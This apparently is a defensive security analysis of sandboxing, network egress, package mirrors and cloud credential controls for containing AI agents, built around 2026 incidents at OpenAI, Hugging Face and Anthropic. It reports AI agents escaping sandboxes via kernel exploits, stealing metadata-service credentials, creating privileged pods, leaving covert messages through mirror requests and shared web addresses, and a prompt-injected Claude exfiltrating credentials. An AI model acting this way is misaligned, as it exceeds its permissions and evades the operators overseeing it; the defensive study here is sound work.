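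Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* requires an operator to give all of a node's GPUs to one virtual machine, and that node cannot also run ordinary GPU containers. Kata Containers' own documentation describes sharing one GPU through vGPU, but NVIDIA does not support this in its Kubernetes setup. A provider with an eight-GPU machine therefore can't use NVIDIA's setup to rent the GPUs to eight customers.

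In return, the host has no NVIDIA driver, and NVIDIA does not list the Container Toolkit among the components for such a node. However, NVIDIA's setup uses QEMU, the monitor that an OpenAI model escaped from in August. Giving one customer all the machine's GPUs reduces this risk somewhat, since an intruder who escapes will find no other customer's GPU work there.

### Hardened containers or microVMs

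A hardened container runs its program as an ordinary user, with few capabilities and a strict system-call filter. Supporters of this approach can fairly argue that a second kernel would have made little difference in many of the break-ins described so far. Wiz did not need a kernel flaw at Hugging Face or SAP, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server. A small company might prevent more damage if its engineers spent their time on networks and permissions rather than on adding a second kernel.

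Containers are also easier to monitor than virtual machines. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes complaints from business customers whose security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, uses to run code. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start.

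The case for microVMs is that containers on a node share a kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let an intruder take over the whole node. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents did this by adapting an exploit for a recently published kernel flaw. Hardening puts many such flaws out of an intruder's reach, but the operator still has to update the shared kernel before an agent tries to exploit the others. SandboxEscapeBench suggests that models can now exploit old kernel flaws fairly reliably. A speaker quoted by The Stack said that microVMs make escape much harder but not impossible, and that secure isolation has to come before performance.

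For code from strangers or capable agents, the microVM seems clearly better when no GPU is involved. Its overhead is modest for any job longer than a few seconds, and large providers already accept it. *SideKernel* (2026) lists AWS Lambda and Fargate, E2B and Vercel Sandbox as users of Firecracker. A company that runs only its own reviewed code has less reason to use one. The remaining controls matter with or without a microVM.

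### Which pods a cluster accepts

An intruder who can create a privileged pod can take over a node without exploiting a kernel flaw. Kubernetes has a built-in admission check that can prevent this, and operators set it to one of three levels for each namespace. The "privileged" level allows everything. "Baseline" rejects privileged pods and pods that mount the host's files or join its network. "Restricted" also requires programs to run as an ordinary user and give up nearly all Linux capabilities.

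Either of the stricter levels would have rejected the privileged pod that OpenAI's agents created in Hugging Face's cluster. The restricted level would also have removed the two capabilities that Wiz used at Replicate. SAP would have needed its own rule to stop Wiz, because both levels allow a pod's containers to see each other's processes and to run as the user ID reserved for Istio's proxy.

These checks use almost no computing power, but they break images that expect to run as root. Storage drivers, network plug-ins and GPU software often need access to the host, so operators exempt the namespaces where these components run. An intruder who can create pods in an exempt namespace avoids the check. At Hugging Face, the storage driver's service account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, so a check with such exemptions might have delayed the agents only briefly. A cluster administrator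 can also get around admission control by changing the rules. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to OpenAI's own cluster before they created a privileged pod there.

Operators need to remove the right to create pods from service accounts that don't use it. Even an ordinary pod can run under any service account in its namespace and read the secrets stored there, so an account that can create pods usually gains many other permissions. The right is easy to overlook because an account that can create scheduled jobs can create pods through them. Removing it mostly takes staff time, since someone has to find out what each piece of third-party software needs. If a program has to create pods, the operator can confine that right to one namespace.

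A separate cluster for untrusted work limits the damage if these rules fail, because the intruder finds no customer database or internal build system there. Programs that merely process untrusted material, as Hugging Face's dataset workers did, should also run in that cluster. OpenAI now includes software that "could be compromised while processing model outputs" among the workloads that need stronger sandboxes. But the operator has to maintain another management interface, and idle machines in one cluster can't run the other's work. The separation fails if both clusters trust the same service, such as Hugging Face's connector with its shared administrator credential.

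### Egress rules outside the sandbox

Default-deny egress stops a sandbox from contacting any destination the operator hasn't permitted. Kubernetes operators can write a network policy that blocks all outgoing traffic from every pod in a namespace, then add exceptions. The main drawback is having to maintain the exceptions, since jobs fail when a service they need changes its address. DNS lookups need their own limits, because a lookup can carry data to whoever runs the DNS server for that name.

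Egress rules work even when the model has been fooled. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have stopped it, because the instructions came from the user and a classifier had nothing unusual to detect.

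A network plug-in usually enforces Kubernetes network policies on the node, where an intruder with root access can remove them. The operator therefore needs a second set of rules enforced outside the node, somewhere the intruder does not control, such as the cloud network's gateway. On 9 July, an agent took over its container's host, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it.

Abdollahi and colleagues put the enforcing software in a second virtual machine, which handles all of the agent's network and file operations. Processor hardware protects the two machines from each other and from the host. On a development board, the design cut network throughput by 51% to 70% and file performance by less than 15%. The prototype needs a security feature of recent Arm processors, and a version for AMD or Intel would require those companies' help.

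An address filter inside an application is weaker than a firewall because it covers only the requests that pass through it. Hugging Face's filter did not cover references to local files or commands that agents ran on a worker. A filter can also approve an address that then redirects the request to a forbidden one. It is still useful because it can apply different rules to different customers' datasets, while a firewall may be unable to distinguish between customers whose traffic comes from the same worker.

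Even a well-placed rule can permit too much. Claude Cowork's rules allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude use an attacker's API key to upload a user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as allowing every function available there. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic can't tell from its servers where a request originated. An intruder with root access to the machine might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy.

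Anthropic says that gVisor and its virtual machines have been dependable, and that its own proxy was the part that failed. Other operators should probably start by reviewing the connecting software they wrote themselves.

### A package mirror that is not a way out

Blocking outbound traffic by default does little good if a permitted package mirror will fetch anything on request. The mirror is also a large program to defend. Willison noted that the release notes for one version of Artifactory, which can serve as such a mirror, listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

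The most useful change is to split the mirror in two. A downloader, which sandboxes cannot contact, fetches approved packages from public registries and copies them to a second server. Sandboxes can read from the second server, but it has no internet access, so an intruder who takes it over cannot use it to get out. With an ordinary caching mirror, the operator relies on the server to refuse requests for arbitrary addresses, and OpenAI's agents got past that kind of restriction in both May and July. The disadvantage of the split is that new packages are unavailable until the operator approves them.

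Sandboxes should have read-only access. Removing the upload credential was not enough at OpenAI, because agents could still create directories without logging in. An agent can even leave a message through a download request if the server adds the requested name to a list that other sandboxes can read. OpenAI found that agents had communicated in a similar way during training, by putting messages into web addresses that appeared on a shared page. A safer mirror serves a fixed set of files and hides its request logs from sandboxes. It also doesn't need to unpack those files, which is the step that let agents run commands on Artifactory on 13 July.

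Hacking tests, ordinary training jobs and employees' software builds should each use a separate package mirror. If OpenAI had created a fresh mirror for each evaluation and deleted it afterwards, later agents would not have found the signing key that earlier ones had left in Artifactory's cache. Separate mirrors take more storage and more work to update, but the operator can create them all from one approved set of packages.

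If the operator knows which packages a job needs, the sandbox may not need a mirror. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that starts each script from a saved container with most of the required libraries already in memory. In a test on 15,000 scripts, this reduced both startup time and total running time. Readie was designed for speed and provides only container-level isolation, but an operator could load packages into a microVM's disk image in the same way. The storage needed depends on how varied the jobs are. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* compares one general image of 1.1 GB with 257 GB of separate environments for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks.

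Prefetching fails when the operator forgets a package, and this can be a security problem. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings especially often when tools or internet access they expected were missing. An evaluator can reduce the risk by running a known solution to each task offline before the test, and by letting the agent stop if something is missing.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI began changing its research sandboxes on 20 July and described the new design in its August report. The report lists nearly every measure under "Changes made", but much of the work was unfinished. The table groups the measures by their status on 26 August 2026.

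| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| A microVM for every job on the research sandbox platform | Required from 20 July |
| Removing Artifactory | Complete: OpenAI first blocked access, then removed it from the platform |
| Blocking new public entry points to the cluster | In place after agents created some on 19 July |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes and two network layers for high-risk code | Described as in force |
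| Limiting outgoing traffic to approved destinations across research clusters | Under way, after OpenAI initially blocked all of it for sandbox jobs |
| Isolating or replacing other services that sandboxes can reach | Under way |
| Tripwires and more sensors on host machines | Under way |
| Tools to stop evaluations across the company by model, task or type | In development |
| Regular attacks on the sandboxes by OpenAI's own models | First assessments under way, automation in development |

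OpenAI's technical report and the summary published the same day differ slightly on sandboxes. The report says high-risk code has to run in virtual machines, while the summary says the company is still "implementing more isolated sandboxes". The July virtual machine rule may have been an emergency measure for one platform, with OpenAI still extending the permanent design to others. Some research was slowly resuming, and some was waiting for further upgrades.

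OpenAI restricts network access at two layers, the sandbox and the wider cluster. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that provides cached pages for particular tasks. This addresses the July failure, provided that the cache does not fail as Artifactory did. The two layers are independent only if no single account can change both. OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop compromised services from altering their own network boundaries. It does not say how sandboxes now get the packages that Artifactory used to supply.

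A tripwire is something that no legitimate job should touch, such as a fake password file, and that raises an alert when touched. Tripwires need few resources and should cause few false alarms, but they catch only intruders who find them, and they help only if somebody acts on the alert.

OpenAI therefore now also expects responders to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, responders would have paused the 19 July runs about five hours before they actually began stopping them. The rule still depends on a person answering, so OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

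## Limiting what stolen credentials can do

An intruder confined by a microVM and a strict firewall can still use any credentials that the sandbox contains or can request. In July 2026, agents at both Hugging Face and OpenAI obtained a machine's credentials from the instance metadata service. An operator can block untrusted code from reaching that service, and can limit what other stolen credentials permit and how long they work.

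### How a hop limit keeps pods from the machine's credentials

Amazon's metadata service has two versions. In the older one, IMDSv1, a program gets the credentials by sending an ordinary web request, so server-side request forgery is enough to steal them.

Before a program can request metadata, IMDSv2 requires it to get a session token by sending a PUT request. The program must then include that token in a header of every metadata request. Most servers open to server-side request forgery send only GET requests, the kind used to fetch web pages, and don't let the attacker add headers, so the attack fails at the first step. According to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*, the service also rejects PUT requests that carry a header proxies commonly add.

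The session token, which is not itself a cloud credential, only lets a program on that machine query the metadata service, and it lasts between one second and six hours, as AWS's *IMDSv2* explains.

An intruder running code in a pod can send both kinds of request, so requiring a session token doesn't stop the intruder unless the hop limit keeps the token from reaching the pod. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. On the reply containing the session token, AWS sets this counter to the hop limit. If the limit is 1, a program running directly on the node receives the reply. An ordinary pod has its own network namespace, so the node has to forward the reply to it, as a router would. The node lowers the counter to zero and discards the packet, so the pod never gets a session token and the service refuses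 its requests for credentials.

### Gaps in the hop limit

The hop limit applies only to the reply that carries the session token. If the operator leaves IMDSv1 enabled, a pod can request credentials without a token. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* lists one setting that makes the token optional and another that requires it. According to AWS, operators who require the token for new machines must also change or replace existing ones.

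A limit of 2 lets the reply reach pods. AWS's basic default is 1, but a customer can require IMDSv2 for all new machines in an account, and according to AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*, that setting also raises the limit to 2. Amazon Linux 2023, AWS's own version of Linux, also uses 2, to support containers. An operator can therefore switch a whole account to the safer IMDSv2 and still leave the node role within reach of every pod. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* warns about this. Hugging Face's dataset workers reportedly used IMDSv2, so their limit was probably 2 or higher.

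Operators often have a practical reason for choosing a limit of 2. HCL Software recommends it to customers who run containers on AWS's managed Kubernetes service because, with a lower limit, pods may get stuck while starting and the cluster may fail to create storage volumes. But an operator can sometimes fix the one program that needs the metadata instead. According to trackr.live, AWS's block-storage driver can get most of what it needs from Kubernetes, although a few of its features still require the metadata service.

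A hop limit of 1 doesn't block replies to pods on the host's network, because they share the node's network namespace and the node doesn't have to forward the reply. Network plug-ins usually have to run this way, but customers' pods rarely do, and the baseline level of Kubernetes' admission check rejects customers' pods that are configured to. An intruder with root access to the node can also query the service as the machine itself, which no rule about pods will prevent.

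### Network blocks, Google and Microsoft

A network policy can block pods' traffic to the metadata service's address. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance* presents this as an alternative to the hop limit. The policy blocks access to both versions of the service, and the operator can exempt a pod that needs access, whereas the hop limit treats all ordinary pods on a machine alike.

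The policy is easier to undo by accident, though. Standard Kubernetes network policies only list permitted traffic, so if an engineer later adds a rule that permits all outgoing traffic from a pod, the pod can reach the metadata service again. The policy also usually doesn't apply to pods on the host's network, and it has to cover the service's IPv6 address on machines where that address is enabled. The hop limit is set in the cloud account, so an intruder who can change only the cluster's rules cannot raise it. Datadog Security Labs recommends the hop limit first and the policy as a second layer. It also publishes a tool that checks whether pods can still reach the service.

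Google's and Microsoft's metadata services have no hop limit. They require a special header, which defeats simple server-side request forgery but doesn't stop code inside a pod. Google's managed Kubernetes service has a feature, Workload Identity Federation, that runs a substitute metadata server on each node. This server intercepts requests from ordinary pods and returns credentials for the pod's own identity. Google turns the feature on for clusters whose nodes it manages, but customers who manage their own nodes have to enable it. Azure's managed Kubernetes service lets an operator block ordinary pods from the metadata service, but this breaks programs that rely on the machine's identity.

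Google's design seems the easiest to adopt, because existing programs can keep using the usual address. It also avoids a problem that Microsoft describes on Azure, where credential theft looks routine because security staff are used to seeing AI workloads contact the metadata service for legitimate reasons.

### An identity for each workload

Programs that used to rely on the node role still need access to storage and databases, and workload identity gives each one its own cloud permissions. Kubernetes issues the pod a signed token that names its service account, the pod, an audience (the system meant to accept the token) and an expiry time. The pod sends this token to the cloud provider, which checks the signature, audience and expiry. The provider then looks up the role that the operator assigned to that service account and returns temporary credentials for it, so the operator doesn't have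 to store a permanent cloud key in the pod.

The audience field prevents an intruder who steals a token meant for a storage service from using it on the cluster's management interface. The pod's name lets the management interface reject tokens from deleted pods. Tokens last about an hour by default, but a Kubernetes compatibility setting can keep the automatically added ones valid for up to a year, for old programs that never reload them. Operators who rely on short-lived tokens should check that setting.

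Workload identity can require extra money and effort. *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* (dylanmtaylor.pages.dev, 2025) describes a cluster on Oracle's cloud, where only the more expensive type of cluster supports workload identity. The owner blocked the metadata service, but one program, which fetched secrets for the others, still used the machine's identity.

An intruder who has a node's identity can also get around the separation between pods, because a node can request tokens for any pod it runs. The security company Calif demonstrated this in a test cluster and notes that most operators pay little attention to which pods share a node. Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has by default stopped a node from requesting tokens for an audience that none of its pods use. According to trackr.live, this restriction would probably not have stopped the agents at Hugging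 Face, because nearly every pod has a token for the management interface.

Operators can therefore keep pods with powerful identities off the nodes that run untrusted code. They can't do this with storage drivers and network plug-ins, which run on every node, so they have to reduce those programs' permissions. AWS recommends removing any permissions the drivers don't use. For its block-storage driver, it offers a setting that removes permission to change the cluster's node records.

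### Passwords that workload identity cannot replace

Some databases and outside services accept only a password or a fixed key. Environment variables are a poor place to store these. As Hatagale notes, a program's environment variables are inherited by every program it starts. They can also end up in crash reports and logs. Moving a password into a file avoids these accidental copies, but that alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the flaw that exposed the worker's environment also let agents read other local files.

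It is better to keep the permanent credential off the worker altogether. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software that Hugging Face used, describes two main ways to do this. In one, a central vault holds the permanent credential and gives programs temporary ones derived from it. Tailscale concedes that this takes a lot of work to set up and maintain, and that people skip security measures that require work. In the other, a program sends requests to a proxy without a credential, and the proxy adds the credential before passing them on.

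Tailscale sells a proxy of this kind and says that full deployment would have prevented agents from reading the 136 keys. That is plausible, but an intruder on the worker could still have sent requests through the proxy, much as Wiz's researchers used the connection of Replicate's director. The proxy therefore has to restrict which requests each program can make. Its log of those requests would also help investigators determine what an intruder did.

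Tailscale also says the reusable VPN key the agents stole was unnecessary, because each build job could have proved its identity with a short-lived token from the build system. Tailscale can also tie a machine's own key to a security chip so that nobody can copy it to another machine. It turned this off by default on Linux and Windows because the chips in some customers' machines caused problems.

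### A one-year token and a one-hour token

Suppose an intruder copies a newly issued token from a pod, and the operator removes the intruder ten minutes later without noticing the theft. The system that accepts the token checks only its signature and expiry. If the token lasts an hour, the intruder can use it for another 50 minutes. If it lasts a year, the intruder can use it for almost 365 days.

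The token's one-hour lifetime makes no difference while the intruder keeps running code in the pod, because the kubelet puts a new token there before each old one expires and the intruder can read it. If the intruder stayed for 60 hours, roughly as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, they would have a valid token the whole time.

| Situation | With a one-year token | With a one-hour token |
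|---|---|---|
| Access after removal, if the intruder stays 10 minutes | Almost 365 days | 50 minutes |
| Access during the stay, if the intruder stays 60 hours | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Access after removal, if the intruder stays 60 hours | About 362 days | At most 1 hour |

An operator could cancel the one-year token early, but only after learning of the theft. Hugging Face's first scan of the attack logs missed most of the stolen secrets. A token that expires by itself protects the operator even if nobody discovers that it was stolen.

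Short-lived credentials would probably have done little to limit the agents at Hugging Face until the agents were removed. The agents first used the VPN key an hour after reading it, and reached the internal connector 2 hours and 20 minutes after reading its credential. If both credentials had lasted only an hour, the stolen copies would have been useless or nearly so by then. But the agents still had root access to nodes in the cluster and could probably have read the replacements.

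Narrow permissions limit what a stolen credential can do from the moment it is stolen. The agents used the connector's credential to get into two clusters within a second, too quickly for any practical expiry time to stop them. They could renew the node role for as long as they ran code on a worker, but they failed to change anything in the cloud account with it. Dark Reading's *Pernicious Permissions* (2023) describes an earlier case in which an attacker broke into a company's Kubernetes cluster and obtained temporary cloud credentials. The company had limited what that identity could do, which reduced the damage.

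Operators can also restrict where a credential works. According to Delinea, agents in the Hugging Face incident used a machine's temporary credentials to send requests from two outside hosting companies. Accepting the credentials only from Hugging Face's own network would have blocked those requests but, like expiry, would have done little about requests sent from the compromised worker itself. An AWS monitoring service can warn when someone uses a machine's credentials elsewhere, but it may start treating continued use as normal and stop warning, so trackr.live advises investigating the first alert.

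### Why a stolen signing key defeats expiry and narrow permissions

An intruder with a signing key can create tokens and choose what they contain. If a token expires in an hour, the intruder can make another, even after losing access to every machine. If one service account has few permissions, the intruder can name a more powerful account in the token. Restricting each token to one audience doesn't help either, because the intruder can fill in whichever audience the target expects.

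A system may still reject a forged token, for example because it keeps its own list of who may do what. trackr.live therefore cautions that the theft at Hugging Face did not automatically open every service that trusted the key. But such a system bases its decision on an identity that the intruder chose.

Replacing the key stops the intruder only when every system that checks tokens stops trusting the old one. Many of these systems check signatures with a stored copy of the key's public half, and some refresh that copy only every few hours. If an operator replaces a key at noon and one service refreshes its copy at 18:00, the intruder can keep signing new tokens for that service until then, however short their lifetimes. Operators therefore need to know how long each service keeps its copy, or be able to clear it in an emergency. According to trackr.live, most companies probably have no written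 record of how long their services keep these copies.

It is safer if no program can read the key. A hardware security module is a device that signs data without releasing its key, and cloud providers offer key management services that do the same. A program sends the module or service the contents of a token and gets a signature back. Amazon's service supports the type of key that agents stole from Hugging Face.

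An intruder who controls the program that issues tokens can still get the service to sign anything. trackr.live recommends putting a small separate signer in front of the key. Before requesting a signature, the signer checks who the token is for, which system will accept it and how long it will last. With both measures, a break-in at the issuer becomes much like the theft of a renewable one-hour token. The intruder can get only the tokens that the signer permits, and only until the operator removes access. Tokens already signed remain valid until they expire, so the signer also has to reject long lifetimes.

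Each new token requires a network request to the key service, which adds delay and means that an outage of the service stops logins. Much existing software is written to read the key from memory or a file, so engineers have to adapt it. In the meantime, an operator can move the issuer to its own nodes and set an alert for anyone reading its key from the cluster. This is a weak substitute, because an intruder with root access to the issuer's node can copy the key from memory or disk without triggering the alert.

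### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face had already rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and tightened admission control when it announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026. It later blocked the metadata service for all pods and moved more programs to workload identity. It also wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution, according to Delinea.

Accounts differ slightly on whether Hugging Face had finished repairing the internal connector, whose single credential had made agents administrators of several clusters. Delinea says that Hugging Face shut the connector down and was rebuilding it. Callahan (2026), in *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem*, lists separate credentials for each cluster among the completed repairs. Both may be right if the new connector was designed to use separate credentials but was not yet running.

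| Repair | What it would have stopped in July | What agents could still have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the metadata service for all pods | Taking the node role's credentials from a worker pod | Using the keys and passwords in the worker's environment |
| Workload identity in place of stored keys | Finding lasting cloud keys on a worker | Using the worker's own permissions while running code there |
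| Stricter admission control | Creating a privileged pod to take over a node | Creating ordinary pods under other service accounts |
| Separate connector credentials for each cluster | Entering several clusters with one credential | Entering any cluster whose credential they found |
| Tighter checks on where requests come from | Using stolen credentials from outside the company's network | Sending the same requests from a compromised machine |
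| Replacing credentials and signing keys | Returning later with stolen copies | Reading the new ones, if they still had access |
| Rebuilding nodes and a core cluster | Returning through programs left on those machines | Getting in again through any flaw still open |

Delinea considers the metadata block the most valuable of these changes for the effort involved, since it only requires a configuration change. The agents' known route to the storage driver's tokens, and from there to root access, began with the node role. Blocking that route would at least have delayed them, but it might not have stopped them, because they had other credentials from the worker and a weekend to look for another way.

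The separate cluster credentials matter most for the later stages, but their value depends on where Hugging Face stores them. If the new credentials were all in one object, like the 136 keys that agents read in July, a single read would expose every cluster again. Each cluster should hold only its own credentials, and these should have only the permissions the connector needs there.

Replacing credentials works only after the intruder is out, because hostile code still running on a node can steal the new ones. The agents' programs restarted themselves, so Hugging Face had good reason to rebuild the nodes as well.

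Delinea argues that Hugging Face was right to replace credentials even on clusters the agents had not entered. The old credentials were permanent and shared, so nobody could prove where an intruder had used them. If each program had had its own short-lived credentials, most of the stolen copies would have expired during the investigation, and Hugging Face could have seen in the access records which program's identity the intruder had used. It would still have had to replace the signing key.
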